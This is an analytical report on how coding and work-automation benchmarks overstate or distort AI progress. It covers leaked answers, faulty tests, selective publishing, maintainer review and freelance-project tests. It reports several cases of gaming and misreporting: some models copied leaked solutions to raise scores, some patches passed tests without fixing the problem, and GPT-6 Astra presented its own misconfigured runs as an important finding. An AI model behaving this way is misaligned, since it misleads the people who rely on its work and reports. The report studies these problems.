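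Other results vary with the setup. Jain reports that closing access lowered the older Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than one point. But *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that the same model's score fell from 57.5% to 50.6% when only the later project history was removed. Telling one small model to inspect the history raised its score by 17 points, so prompts can make a large difference. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had also found and closed these leaks. In its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% or 54.7%, depending on the scaffold, compared with the 57.7% OpenAI reported. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored three points above Anthropic's figure, so leaks aren't the only reason results differ.

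Blocking the internet may also deprive an agent of legitimate help, such as documentation. A professional programmer who found an existing fix online would be right to use it. But most new work has no existing fix to find, so a score that depends on finding one overstates what the agent can do.

Leaks can also change rankings. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its coding index with another test after finding that some models had copied solutions. GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

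### How faults distort a trend

Over-strict tests lower scores, while lenient tests and leaked answers raise them. It is less obvious how these flaws affect the trend in scores from one model to the next. In the invented cases below, an older model can solve 60% of the tasks by itself and a newer one can solve 70%, so the true gain is always 10 points.

| Fault in the benchmark | Older model's score | Newer model's score | Apparent gain |
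|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| 20% of tasks reject all correct patches | 48 | 56 | 8 |
| 20% of tasks accept any patch | 68 | 76 | 8 |
| Both models look up 30% of the answers they can't work out | 72 | 79 | 7 |
| Only the newer model looks up 30% of those answers | 60 | 79 | 19 |
| 20% of tasks reject correct patches, but the newer model remembers the hidden details | 48 | 70 | 22 |

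A benchmark fault that affects an older and a newer model equally makes the gain between them look smaller, even if it raises both scores. The gain looks too large when the newer model is better at exploiting the fault. Judging whether scores exaggerate progress therefore requires knowing how exploitation has changed between models, as well as how many tasks are faulty.

Over-strict tests can also make progress appear to level off. In the second case, the score cannot exceed 80%, and a model that solves 95% of the tasks would score 76%. Faulty tests would account for 20 of the 24 points it misses. Further improvement could add only 4 points, which might look like diminishing returns.

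Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, make it possible to compare gains with and without access to the answers.

| Change | Gain with open access (points) | Gain with closed access (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, both at maximum effort | 14.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, from low to maximum effort | 11.7 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, both at extra-high effort | −1.2 | −0.8 |

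About 60% of the apparent progress between the two Claude models disappeared when Cursor closed access to leaked answers, a pass-through of 0.4 from the open test to the closed one. About a third of the gain from extra effort also disappeared, so leaked answers can exaggerate the benefit of more computing power too. The two GPT models showed no such effect.

Leaks may have inflated progress on SWE-bench Pro less than Cursor's figures imply. If Claude Opus 4.6 gained less than a point from leaks and Claude Opus 4.8 gained 14, leaks added more than 13 points to the apparent progress between them. That falls to about 7 points if the older model gained about 7, as the study of agent trajectories found.

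### Choosing which scores to publish

A benchmark with sound tasks can still mislead if developers choose which results the public sees. The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a request, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, converts the votes into a score for each model. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests.

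*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 developers. It also used live contests from January to March 2025 to identify models that developers were testing privately. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google had tested 10. It found no private tests by academic laboratories. A developer could test many versions, release the one with the highest score and keep the other scores private.

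*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates how much a developer could gain by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score, but its results are inconsistent: about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage, and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena calculates that selection adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the advantage fades as new users vote.

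Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied that the error margins of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. LMArena's point about new votes is a better answer, because votes cast after a model's release are not selected this way. But until then, the published score had included votes from the testing period. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

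New votes don't remove an advantage that comes from real differences between versions. LMArena considers this a benefit because testing helps developers find their best model. But the version voters like most may not be the best at other work. Meta's Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to human voters, and Willison (2025) quotes the operators as saying Meta should have made this clearer.

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained copies of a model on data with different shares of Chatbot Arena material. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test modelled on the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the same training might not have helped as much with human voters. The experiment still shows that a model's score on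 one test can double without much improvement elsewhere.

Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers, including the lead authors, worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena was defending its own leaderboard. The two sides largely agree that private testing took place and that selection can raise a score, but they disagree about how much it does so and whether all developers had the same opportunity to test privately.

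As with leaks, the effect on a trend depends on whether the practice grows. If every developer always tests 10 versions, picking the best one raises old and new scores alike. If developers test more versions each year, the top score can rise even when the models don't improve.

Developers can also choose which benchmarks to report, including ones that nobody else can inspect. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, gives the example of GPT-5.5. OpenAI announced that the model scored 73.1% on an internal programming test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but gave no results for rival models and didn't disclose the tasks or how it had checked them. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with a record of audits, known leaks and hidden requirements, and a second score on the cleaner tasks where possible. OpenAI's audits fall short of this standard because it didn't publish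 its verdict on each task, so outside researchers can't exclude the tasks it considered broken and recalculate older models' scores. Those recalculated scores would show how much of the past trend came from faults in the test.

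## Professional review of work that passed automatic tests

Even a benchmark with no faulty tasks can check only what someone has managed to write as a test. A software project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether a patch is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated code alone. To measure how much these standards matter, researchers can have maintainers review the same AI-written patches that the automatic tests scored. The model, tasks and effort are then the same for both scores, so any difference comes from how the patches were judged.

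### A pilot with 18 tasks

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, applied this kind of review to 18 tasks from two large open-source projects in its trial of developer productivity. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 20 minutes to four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests 38% of the time.

METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions, leaving out runs in which it had found the human solution online. None of the 15 was ready to merge. The table shows how many had each kind of fault.

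| Fault | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was a good sign that the main function worked, but a poor guide to the other faults. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of about 26 minutes to get each of the four passing submissions ready to merge. This is a third of the average time needed to do a task from scratch, so the agent's work had some value even though none of it was finished.

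Four submissions are a very small sample. If half of all test-passing submissions were good enough to merge, four rejections in a row would still happen one time in 16. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards for tests and documentation.

### Four maintainers and 296 submissions

In March 2026, METR published a larger study, for which it recruited four real maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The AI patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025.

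The maintainers reviewed 296 AI submissions, of which 265 had passed the automatic tests. The other 31 had failed and were included as a check. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they would for a real contribution, and either accepted each patch or asked for changes. They knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI systems, since all four passing submissions in the pilot lacked tests.

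METR assumed that the maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automatic tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of the 27 tasks checked, and correcting for this barely changed the results. But OpenAI's audit found a much higher rate of faulty tests among the tasks that models often fail, so METR's assumption may still make the maintainers look somewhat stricter than they are.

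### The human baseline

As a control, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches for the same tasks. The projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. A rejection therefore doesn't always mean that a patch is bad. Reviewers disagree about style, and these reviewers lacked the automatic checks that normally help them.

METR allows for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

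adjusted acceptance = share of AI patches accepted ÷ 0.68.

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted acceptance is 50%, because 34% is half the human baseline of 68%. A model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

The baseline is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches. The true figure could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, so the same 34% could become anything from 62% down to 42% after adjustment. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The adjustment also corrects only for good patches that reviewers reject. If they sometimes accept bad ones, the adjusted figure will be too high. But a maintainer who recognised an old human patch might have been more willing to accept it, which would make the adjusted figures for AI too low.

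After the adjustment, the models' automatic test scores averaged 24.2 points higher than their acceptance rates (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These two figures imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. So they accepted roughly 40% of the AI patches that had passed, compared with 68% of the human ones. The gap between test scores and acceptance rates appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

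METR also converted the results into time horizons.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | 50% horizon, by tests (minutes) | 50% horizon, by maintainers (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 | 8 |

The time horizons are rough estimates because SWE-bench Verified gives only broad ranges for how long its tasks take people. But the horizons differ far more between the two grading methods than between most of the models.

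### Why maintainers rejected patches

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed the tests without properly solving the problem. Acceptance hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now failed only on quality. A yes-or-no verdict doesn't capture this improvement.

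GPT-5 did much worse than Claude Opus 4 on code quality, even though the two models passed almost exactly the same number of tests.

The models' scores still fell by about half when METR tried a looser standard, in case the maintainers had been too strict. Under this standard, a patch was successful if it passed the tests and a maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches were judged to be that close.

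### Is acceptance rising more slowly than test scores?

The level gap shows that SWE-bench Verified overstated how many finished patches these models produced. The evidence is much weaker for the trend, which determines whether later gains on the benchmark were worth less than earlier ones.

METR fitted a straight line to each set of scores by release date. After adjustment, acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. Without adjustment, the difference was 15.5 points. These two differences imply that the test score rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18, or roughly 0.66 points for each point gained on the test. But the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from about −1 to 20 points a year. If the test score rose by 28 points a year, the gain in adjusted acceptance per test point could be anywhere from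 about 0.3 to slightly above 1.

The estimate also changes a great deal with the choice of models and projects.

| Results included | Trend gap (points a year) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All, adjusted | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All, unadjusted | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Leading models only, adjusted | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only, adjusted | 23.7 | 10.5 |

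More than half of the trend gap disappears when the comparison is restricted to leading models, which excludes only GPT-5. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test score. Four of the five models came out within about seven months of each other, so the slope depends heavily on the fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The standard errors don't reflect any of this because they are calculated for a fixed set of models. METR itself calls the trend result only suggestive.

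Even if the figure of 9.6 points a year is right, it doesn't show diminishing returns. A similar gap would appear if maintainers always accepted the same share of the patches that pass the tests. On METR's adjusted averages, that share is about 58% (33 ÷ 58, calculated from unrounded figures). If the test score rose by 28 points a year, acceptance would then rise by about 16, leaving a gap of 12 points a year, slightly more than METR found. The results are therefore compatible with each extra point on the tests always having brought the same gain in acceptance, of less than one point.

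### The dispute over flat merge rates

Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* went further, concluding from the same data that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. It compared three descriptions of the maintainers' acceptance rates: a steady rise, a single step up around the end of 2024, and no change. The author left out one model at a time, fitted each description to the other four and measured how badly it predicted the missing one. No change predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the steady rise.

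These figures correspond to typical errors of about 11, 11 and 10 percentage points, so the three descriptions did almost equally badly. The method also puts a sloping line at a disadvantage when there are only five models. To predict Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, it has to extend a line fitted to seven months of releases back another eight months. If individual models typically land 7 points above or below the true trend, then with these release dates "no change" would predict better on average unless the true rise in acceptance was more than about 13 points a year. METR's unadjusted estimate of the rise is about 12.5 points a year, so "no change" could be expected to predict better even if that estimate was exactly right.

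Forum commenters on *Are LLMs not getting better?* complained that the five models included both flagships and cheaper versions but not Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which many programmers considered a clear improvement. The post concedes that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for newer models, but adds that people had announced similar leaps throughout 2025 and the merge rates hadn't shown them.

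According to another reply, most of the recent progress came from better scaffolds. METR ran every model in the same scaffold, so its study could not have detected such progress.

### One attempt, without feedback

The study's conditions were harder than those of ordinary work. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises the patch after getting a reviewer's comments. METR also put little effort into prompting the models to follow each project's conventions, and it expects that better prompts would fix many of the faults. For these reasons, METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't produce acceptable patches.

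The issues were also old, so the maintainers had to judge the patches against the project as it was at the time. This could have made them stricter or more lenient, but it applied to the human patches too. Seeing the same issue several times, with patches from different models, had no detectable effect on their decisions.

These conditions probably affect the level gap more than the trend gap, since every model faced them. But if newer models make better use of feedback, comparing first attempts understates how much they have improved.

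### Evidence from newer models

FrontierCode, a benchmark that requires patches good enough to merge, comes closest to repeating the study with 2026 models. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that maintainers of 36 projects wrote the criteria for their own tasks. A patch that misses any criterion classed as a "blocker" scores zero. A patch that meets all the blockers earns a weighted share of the remaining marks, so the score isn't the percentage of patches that a maintainer would merge. Automatic tests and an AI model apply the criteria, so the maintainers don't judge each patch themselves.

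One task is to write a new function that prints every warning message. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The output was identical, so the code would pass an ordinary test. It failed the maintainer's criteria because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

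Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) set a stricter standard in October, with 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by about 10 points on version 1.1 (54.6% to 44.2%) and by about 28 points on version 2.0 (45.5% to 17.7%). The stronger model's lead grew on the stricter test, which is the opposite of what diminishing returns would predict. But version 2.0 also has larger tasks from more projects, so stricter judging may not fully explain the larger lead. Cognition runs the benchmark and also sells a coding agent.

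Merge decisions on real pull requests, which GitHub records, are another possible source of evidence. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares merge rates for AI pull requests across agents and quarters. It suggests that development teams get better at prompting agents and checking the agents' code with experience. If so, a rising merge rate wouldn't necessarily mean that the models had improved.

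A steady merge rate could also hide an improvement, because reviewing has become more common. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of projects that merged their AI pull requests without review fell from over 50% early in the study period to about 12% by February 2026. Suppose projects merged 65 of every 100 AI pull requests throughout, but the number they merged without review fell from 30 to 10. If reviewers looked at all the others, the share they accepted would have risen from 50% (35 of 70) to 61% (55 of 90).

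Comparisons with human merge rates have a similar problem. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which covers changes meant to make software run faster, found that projects merged 41% of the agents' changes and 80% of the humans'. When a reviewer had formally approved the change, the rates were 95% and 96%. When nobody had, they were 12% and 61%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall difference. Someone other than the author merged 39% of the agents' changes and 35% of the humans', so much of the human advantage may come from developers merging their own work.

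Maintainers' impressions are less systematic but more recent. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, De Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to his terminal software now involve AI. He writes that AI fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right over the past year. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) found that the share of pull requests failing automated checks hardly changed after upgrades to the models in Claude Code, rising by 0.3 points (interval −1.4 to 2.0). Both findings can be true because a patch can pass a project's checks and still be the wrong fix, and developers may give better models harder work.

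A maintainer's approval is also an imperfect measure of success. *Merged, Not Measured* timed 30 of the merged fixes and found that only 18 delivered the promised speed-up, while nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from AI agents and 5,044 from people in the same projects. The agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix. If 10% of human changes needed one, for example, about 15% of the agents' changes would. In about 70% of cases, the same agent that wrote the original change also wrote the fix.

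## Tests built from paid and in-house work

Several newer tests give an AI agent a whole job, such as a freelance commission or a task from a research organisation's ordinary work. People, or an AI model in the cheaper versions, then judge whether the result is good enough. These jobs involve more than patching an old bug, which is a small part of a programmer's work and starts after someone else has described the problem and prepared the code.

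### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, built a test from 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed. They recruited 358 freelancers through the website Upwork and paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work. A smaller number of projects came from elsewhere, including work the team found online and got permission to use. The agent receives each project's brief and input files, and the judges also have the professional's finished work.

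The projects took the professionals an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $633, though half took under 11.5 hours and half cost $200 or less. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes some of the public examples. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it. Another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments.

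The team left out work that needs physical labour or contact with the client, takes months to show results, or is hard for judges to inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. The remaining projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and lean towards design, video, audio and 3D modelling, where models are relatively weak. Mazeika and colleagues reply that earlier tests leaned towards software, research and writing, which make up a much smaller share of real freelance work.

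Judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's by this standard. The team first tried grading the work against rubrics (lists of requirements), but found that a design could meet every item and still look amateurish.

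Three people judge each project, and the majority decides. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. But almost all of the early work was bad, and two judges who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that judges agree on which projects succeeded. Agreement on successes matters more now that models succeed more often.

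### From 6 projects to 99

The best automation rate has risen quickly since the test was released in October 2025. The last column below shows each rate as a number of projects.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate (%) | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5 | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 | 99 |

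The July result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which also gives 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The November result comes from Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), which also gives about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, luck could move a score of 15.8% by about 5 points in either direction. Luck could therefore explain the early differences of a few projects, but not the rise to 41.3%.

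The rate has doubled roughly every three months. Hinchcliffe points out that this can't continue, because the rate can't exceed 100%. One more doubling would bring it to about 83%, so it couldn't double again after that.

The models also had much better working conditions in July than in the first round, when they had one hour and a budget of $30 per project and lacked much of the software a professional would use. Of the failed projects, 35.7% were incomplete (such as a video cut short) and 17.6% had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files. More time and better software could fix some of these faults without any improvement in the model.

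By July, each agent had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics processor if it needed one. The Center for AI Safety ran the models in their developers' own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and added a tool for operating the screen. It also had a second agent review each piece of work as a demanding client would. The first agent kept revising until the second accepted the work or the budget ran out.

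The published results don't include an older model rerun under the July conditions, so nobody can say exactly how much of the rise came from the models. Two comparisons suggest that much of it did. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75% even though, according to Brand and Burnham, it already had more software and a much longer time limit. In July, Claude Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8 in the same kind of setup, but Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because its tokens cost more.

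### What an automated project is worth

The automation rate gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $5,000 animation. If all 38 of Claude Fable 5's successes had been $200 projects, they would have made up about 5% of the test's total value of roughly $144,000.

Mazeika and colleagues therefore also measure *autoflation*, the fall in the cost of the whole set of projects if a client always uses the cheapest method that works:

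autoflation = 1 − (sum of the lowest successful costs ÷ sum of the human costs).

When the AI fails a project, the autoflation formula counts the cost of human work but leaves out the money spent on the failed attempt. This omission matters a great deal when most attempts fail. Suppose that ten projects cost $200 each from a freelancer, and that an AI attempt costs $50 and succeeds on one of them. Autoflation is 7.5%, because the total falls from $2,000 to $1,850. But a client who can't tell in advance which project will succeed has to pay $500 for ten AI attempts and $1,800 for freelancers to do the other nine projects. The total is $2,300, or 15% more than using freelancers for everything.

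Fable 5 had a limit of $150 per project and a success rate of 15.8%, so each acceptable piece of work could have cost up to $949 in AI use, more than the average freelance price of $633. The actual cost was lower because most projects didn't reach the limit. At a success rate of 41.3%, the same limit would give a maximum of $363. Somebody would still have to check every piece of work, but a higher success rate could make the attempts worth paying for. An extra percentage point of success in this range may therefore be worth more to a client than a point gained at lower success rates.

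### An automatic judge that overrated newer models

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers set the judge's threshold so that its overall acceptance rate on four earlier systems matched that of the human judges, then used it on two newer models.

| System | Accepted by human judges (%) | Accepted by automatic judge (%) |
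|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems, combined | 3.3 | about 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 | 17.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 | 18.8 |

The close match in the first row doesn't show that the automatic judge is accurate, because the researchers chose the threshold to produce that match. On the newer models, the judge's figures were two to three times too high. It exaggerated the improvement even more. Acceptance rose by about 16 points from the earlier systems to Claude Opus 4.8 according to the judge, but by 5 according to people, a pass-through of about 0.3.

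It still ranked the models nearly correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). As with the ImageNet retests, the ranking was more reliable than the scores.

The researchers think the judge failed because it was bad at using professional software. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it to notice that the picture wasn't made from the model.

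The critic agent may have contributed too. In July, the agents revised their work until an AI critic approved it, and an AI judge may miss some of the same flaws as that critic. If so, the revisions would have raised the automatic score more than the human one. Testing the same models without the critic would help show how much this matters.

### Success and the length of a project

The Center for AI Safety also checked whether models did worse on projects that had taken professionals longer, and found that success rates were flat or rose slightly with human working time. It therefore did not calculate time horizons of the kind METR publishes. A time horizon is the task length at which a model's chance of success falls to 50%, and there is no such length if the chance is the same for short and long tasks alike.

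Agents still cannot do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a fast-moving game. They can, however, finish some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours. A time horizon measured on programming tasks is therefore a poor guide to the length of freelance project an agent can handle.

Length may still affect success within one kind of work. Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of short illustration projects and 20% of long ones, and on 10% of short music projects and 5% of long ones. If 80% of the short projects are music and 80% of the long ones are illustration, the overall success rate is 14% on short projects and 17% on long ones. The overall rate rises with length even though the rate in each field falls. The July models also succeeded on too few projects for a slight trend to be visible.

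### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI tested whether models could do the work of its staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, from October 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research project design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, without human help.

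Epoch marked the work against the requirements it would set for an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of these requirements. The researchers count a task as ready to hand over only at 100%, and they would have rejected or sent back all of the work if a person had submitted it. As in the calculation for jobs with ten requirements, a model can meet a respectable share of requirements on average and still finish almost no jobs.

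The missing 35% also tended to be the harder part. Models were good at suggesting research directions but worse at turning them into useful experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who trusted the report would have been worse off than with no report, no matter how many other requirements it met.

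Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 could do it. The model usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A test that keeps dropping solved tasks will make progress look slower than it is. If the chart had remained as a twelfth task with a score of 100%, an average of 65% would have become about 68%.

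In the November round, Hong found that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre to the standard Epoch expects of a contractor. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and were poor at identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, which is another reason to be wary of AI judges.

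If the tasks and marking in the two rounds were similar enough to compare, the results suggest that a higher index score came with much better task performance for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. Anthropic's Fable gained about 8 points on the index between versions 5.1 and 5.2, and 17 points on Epoch's tasks. OpenAI's Astra gained about 5 points on the index between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, and nothing on the tasks. With so few tasks, a couple of unlucky attempts could shift an average by several points. But 17 points is a large difference between two models that a buyer would have considered equal based on the index.

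### Why similar tests give such different scores

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham compared the Remote Labor Index with two other tests of office and creative work, OpenAI's GDPval and Mercor's APEX-Agents. GDPval takes its tasks from 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to the US economy. APEX-Agents covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
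|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Origin | Past freelance projects | Written by experts | Written by experts |
| Average human time (hours) | 29 | 7 | 2 |
| Judge | People, against human work | People, against human work | AI model, against a rubric |
| Best score, February 2026 (%) | 4 | 74 | 30 |

The difference between 4% and 74% comes partly from the kind of work. A typical GDPval task is to prepare a price quote in a spreadsheet or answer a letter about a pension plan, and AI models handle text and office files much better than video or 3D design. The information needed for a GDPval task also either comes with the task or has to be found online. About 5% of the tasks involve forecasts or analysis of periods that have since passed, so a model with web access can look up what happened.

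Human working time doesn't explain the pattern, since APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but not the highest score. Its designers deliberately made the tasks harder for models, partly by using language models, and surrounded the relevant documents with duplicates and files from unrelated projects. Brand and Burnham also suspect its software held models back by making them choose among 79 tools.

The GDPval figure also depends on whether ties count as successes. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consists of 60% wins over the human expert and 14% ties. GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting scored 71%, with 50% wins and 21% ties. The two models are 3 points apart with ties included and 10 points apart on wins alone. Counting ties makes more sense for measuring automation, because a client who would be happy with either piece of work doesn't need the AI's to be better.

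*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes Agents' Last Exam as a test of long tasks for agents. The scoring rule can make a large difference to its results. According to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, the best setup in June 2026, GPT-5.5 in Codex, passed 24.0% of the tasks but had an average score of 42.8%. Another setup with the same model averaged 45.8% but passed slightly fewer tasks. Most setups passed no tasks on the hardest of the three levels. The pass rate matters more to a company that wants finished work, while the average may matter more to one whose staff will complete the job.

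The choice of fields also affects the scores. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object that the fields in GDPval and Agents' Last Exam were chosen by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. They think a test of leading models should concentrate on work valuable enough to justify the price of those models. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. This choice is reasonable for tracking the most profitable uses of AI, but poor for estimating how much of all work AI can do.

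### Work that the tests leave out

Even a broad collection of tests misses most occupations. Mercor's October 2026 map shows coverage of 208 of 923 occupations, about 23%. Mercor sells evaluation data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in pointing out gaps. Occupations that are covered may also be tested on few tasks. GDPval, for example, has only 30 per occupation.

The tests also leave out much of the work within an occupation. In all three tests that Brand and Burnham reviewed, the agent gets one set of instructions and delivers one result. It doesn't have to find out what the client really wants, respond to criticism or fit the work to a company's policies. Someone has also gathered the necessary files and removed confidential details, which may have simplified the files. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that professionals delegate more of their work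 and spend more time planning and checking it, as programmers already do.

These omissions mostly make the tests easier than real jobs. But working without feedback can make a task harder, since a freelancer can usually ask the client a question or send a draft. An agent that fails on a single attempt might have succeeded after one round of comments.

### Freelance success and the Epoch index

The Remote Labor Index now covers enough models for a rough comparison with general benchmark scores. The table shows its results beside Epoch Capabilities Index scores, which come from Mantell and Stewart for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and from Hinchcliffe for Claude Fable 5.2.

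| Model | Epoch index | Automation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 150 | 3.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | 21.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 174 | 41.3 |

Two models with the same index score completed almost the same share of freelance projects, unlike the two that differed by 17 points on Epoch's own tasks. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5, the share of freelance projects completed rose by about 0.9 percentage points per index point. From Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, it rose by about 4 per index point. The index scores are uncertain, but even if the true gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 were 10 index points instead of 5, the rise would still be about 2 per index point.

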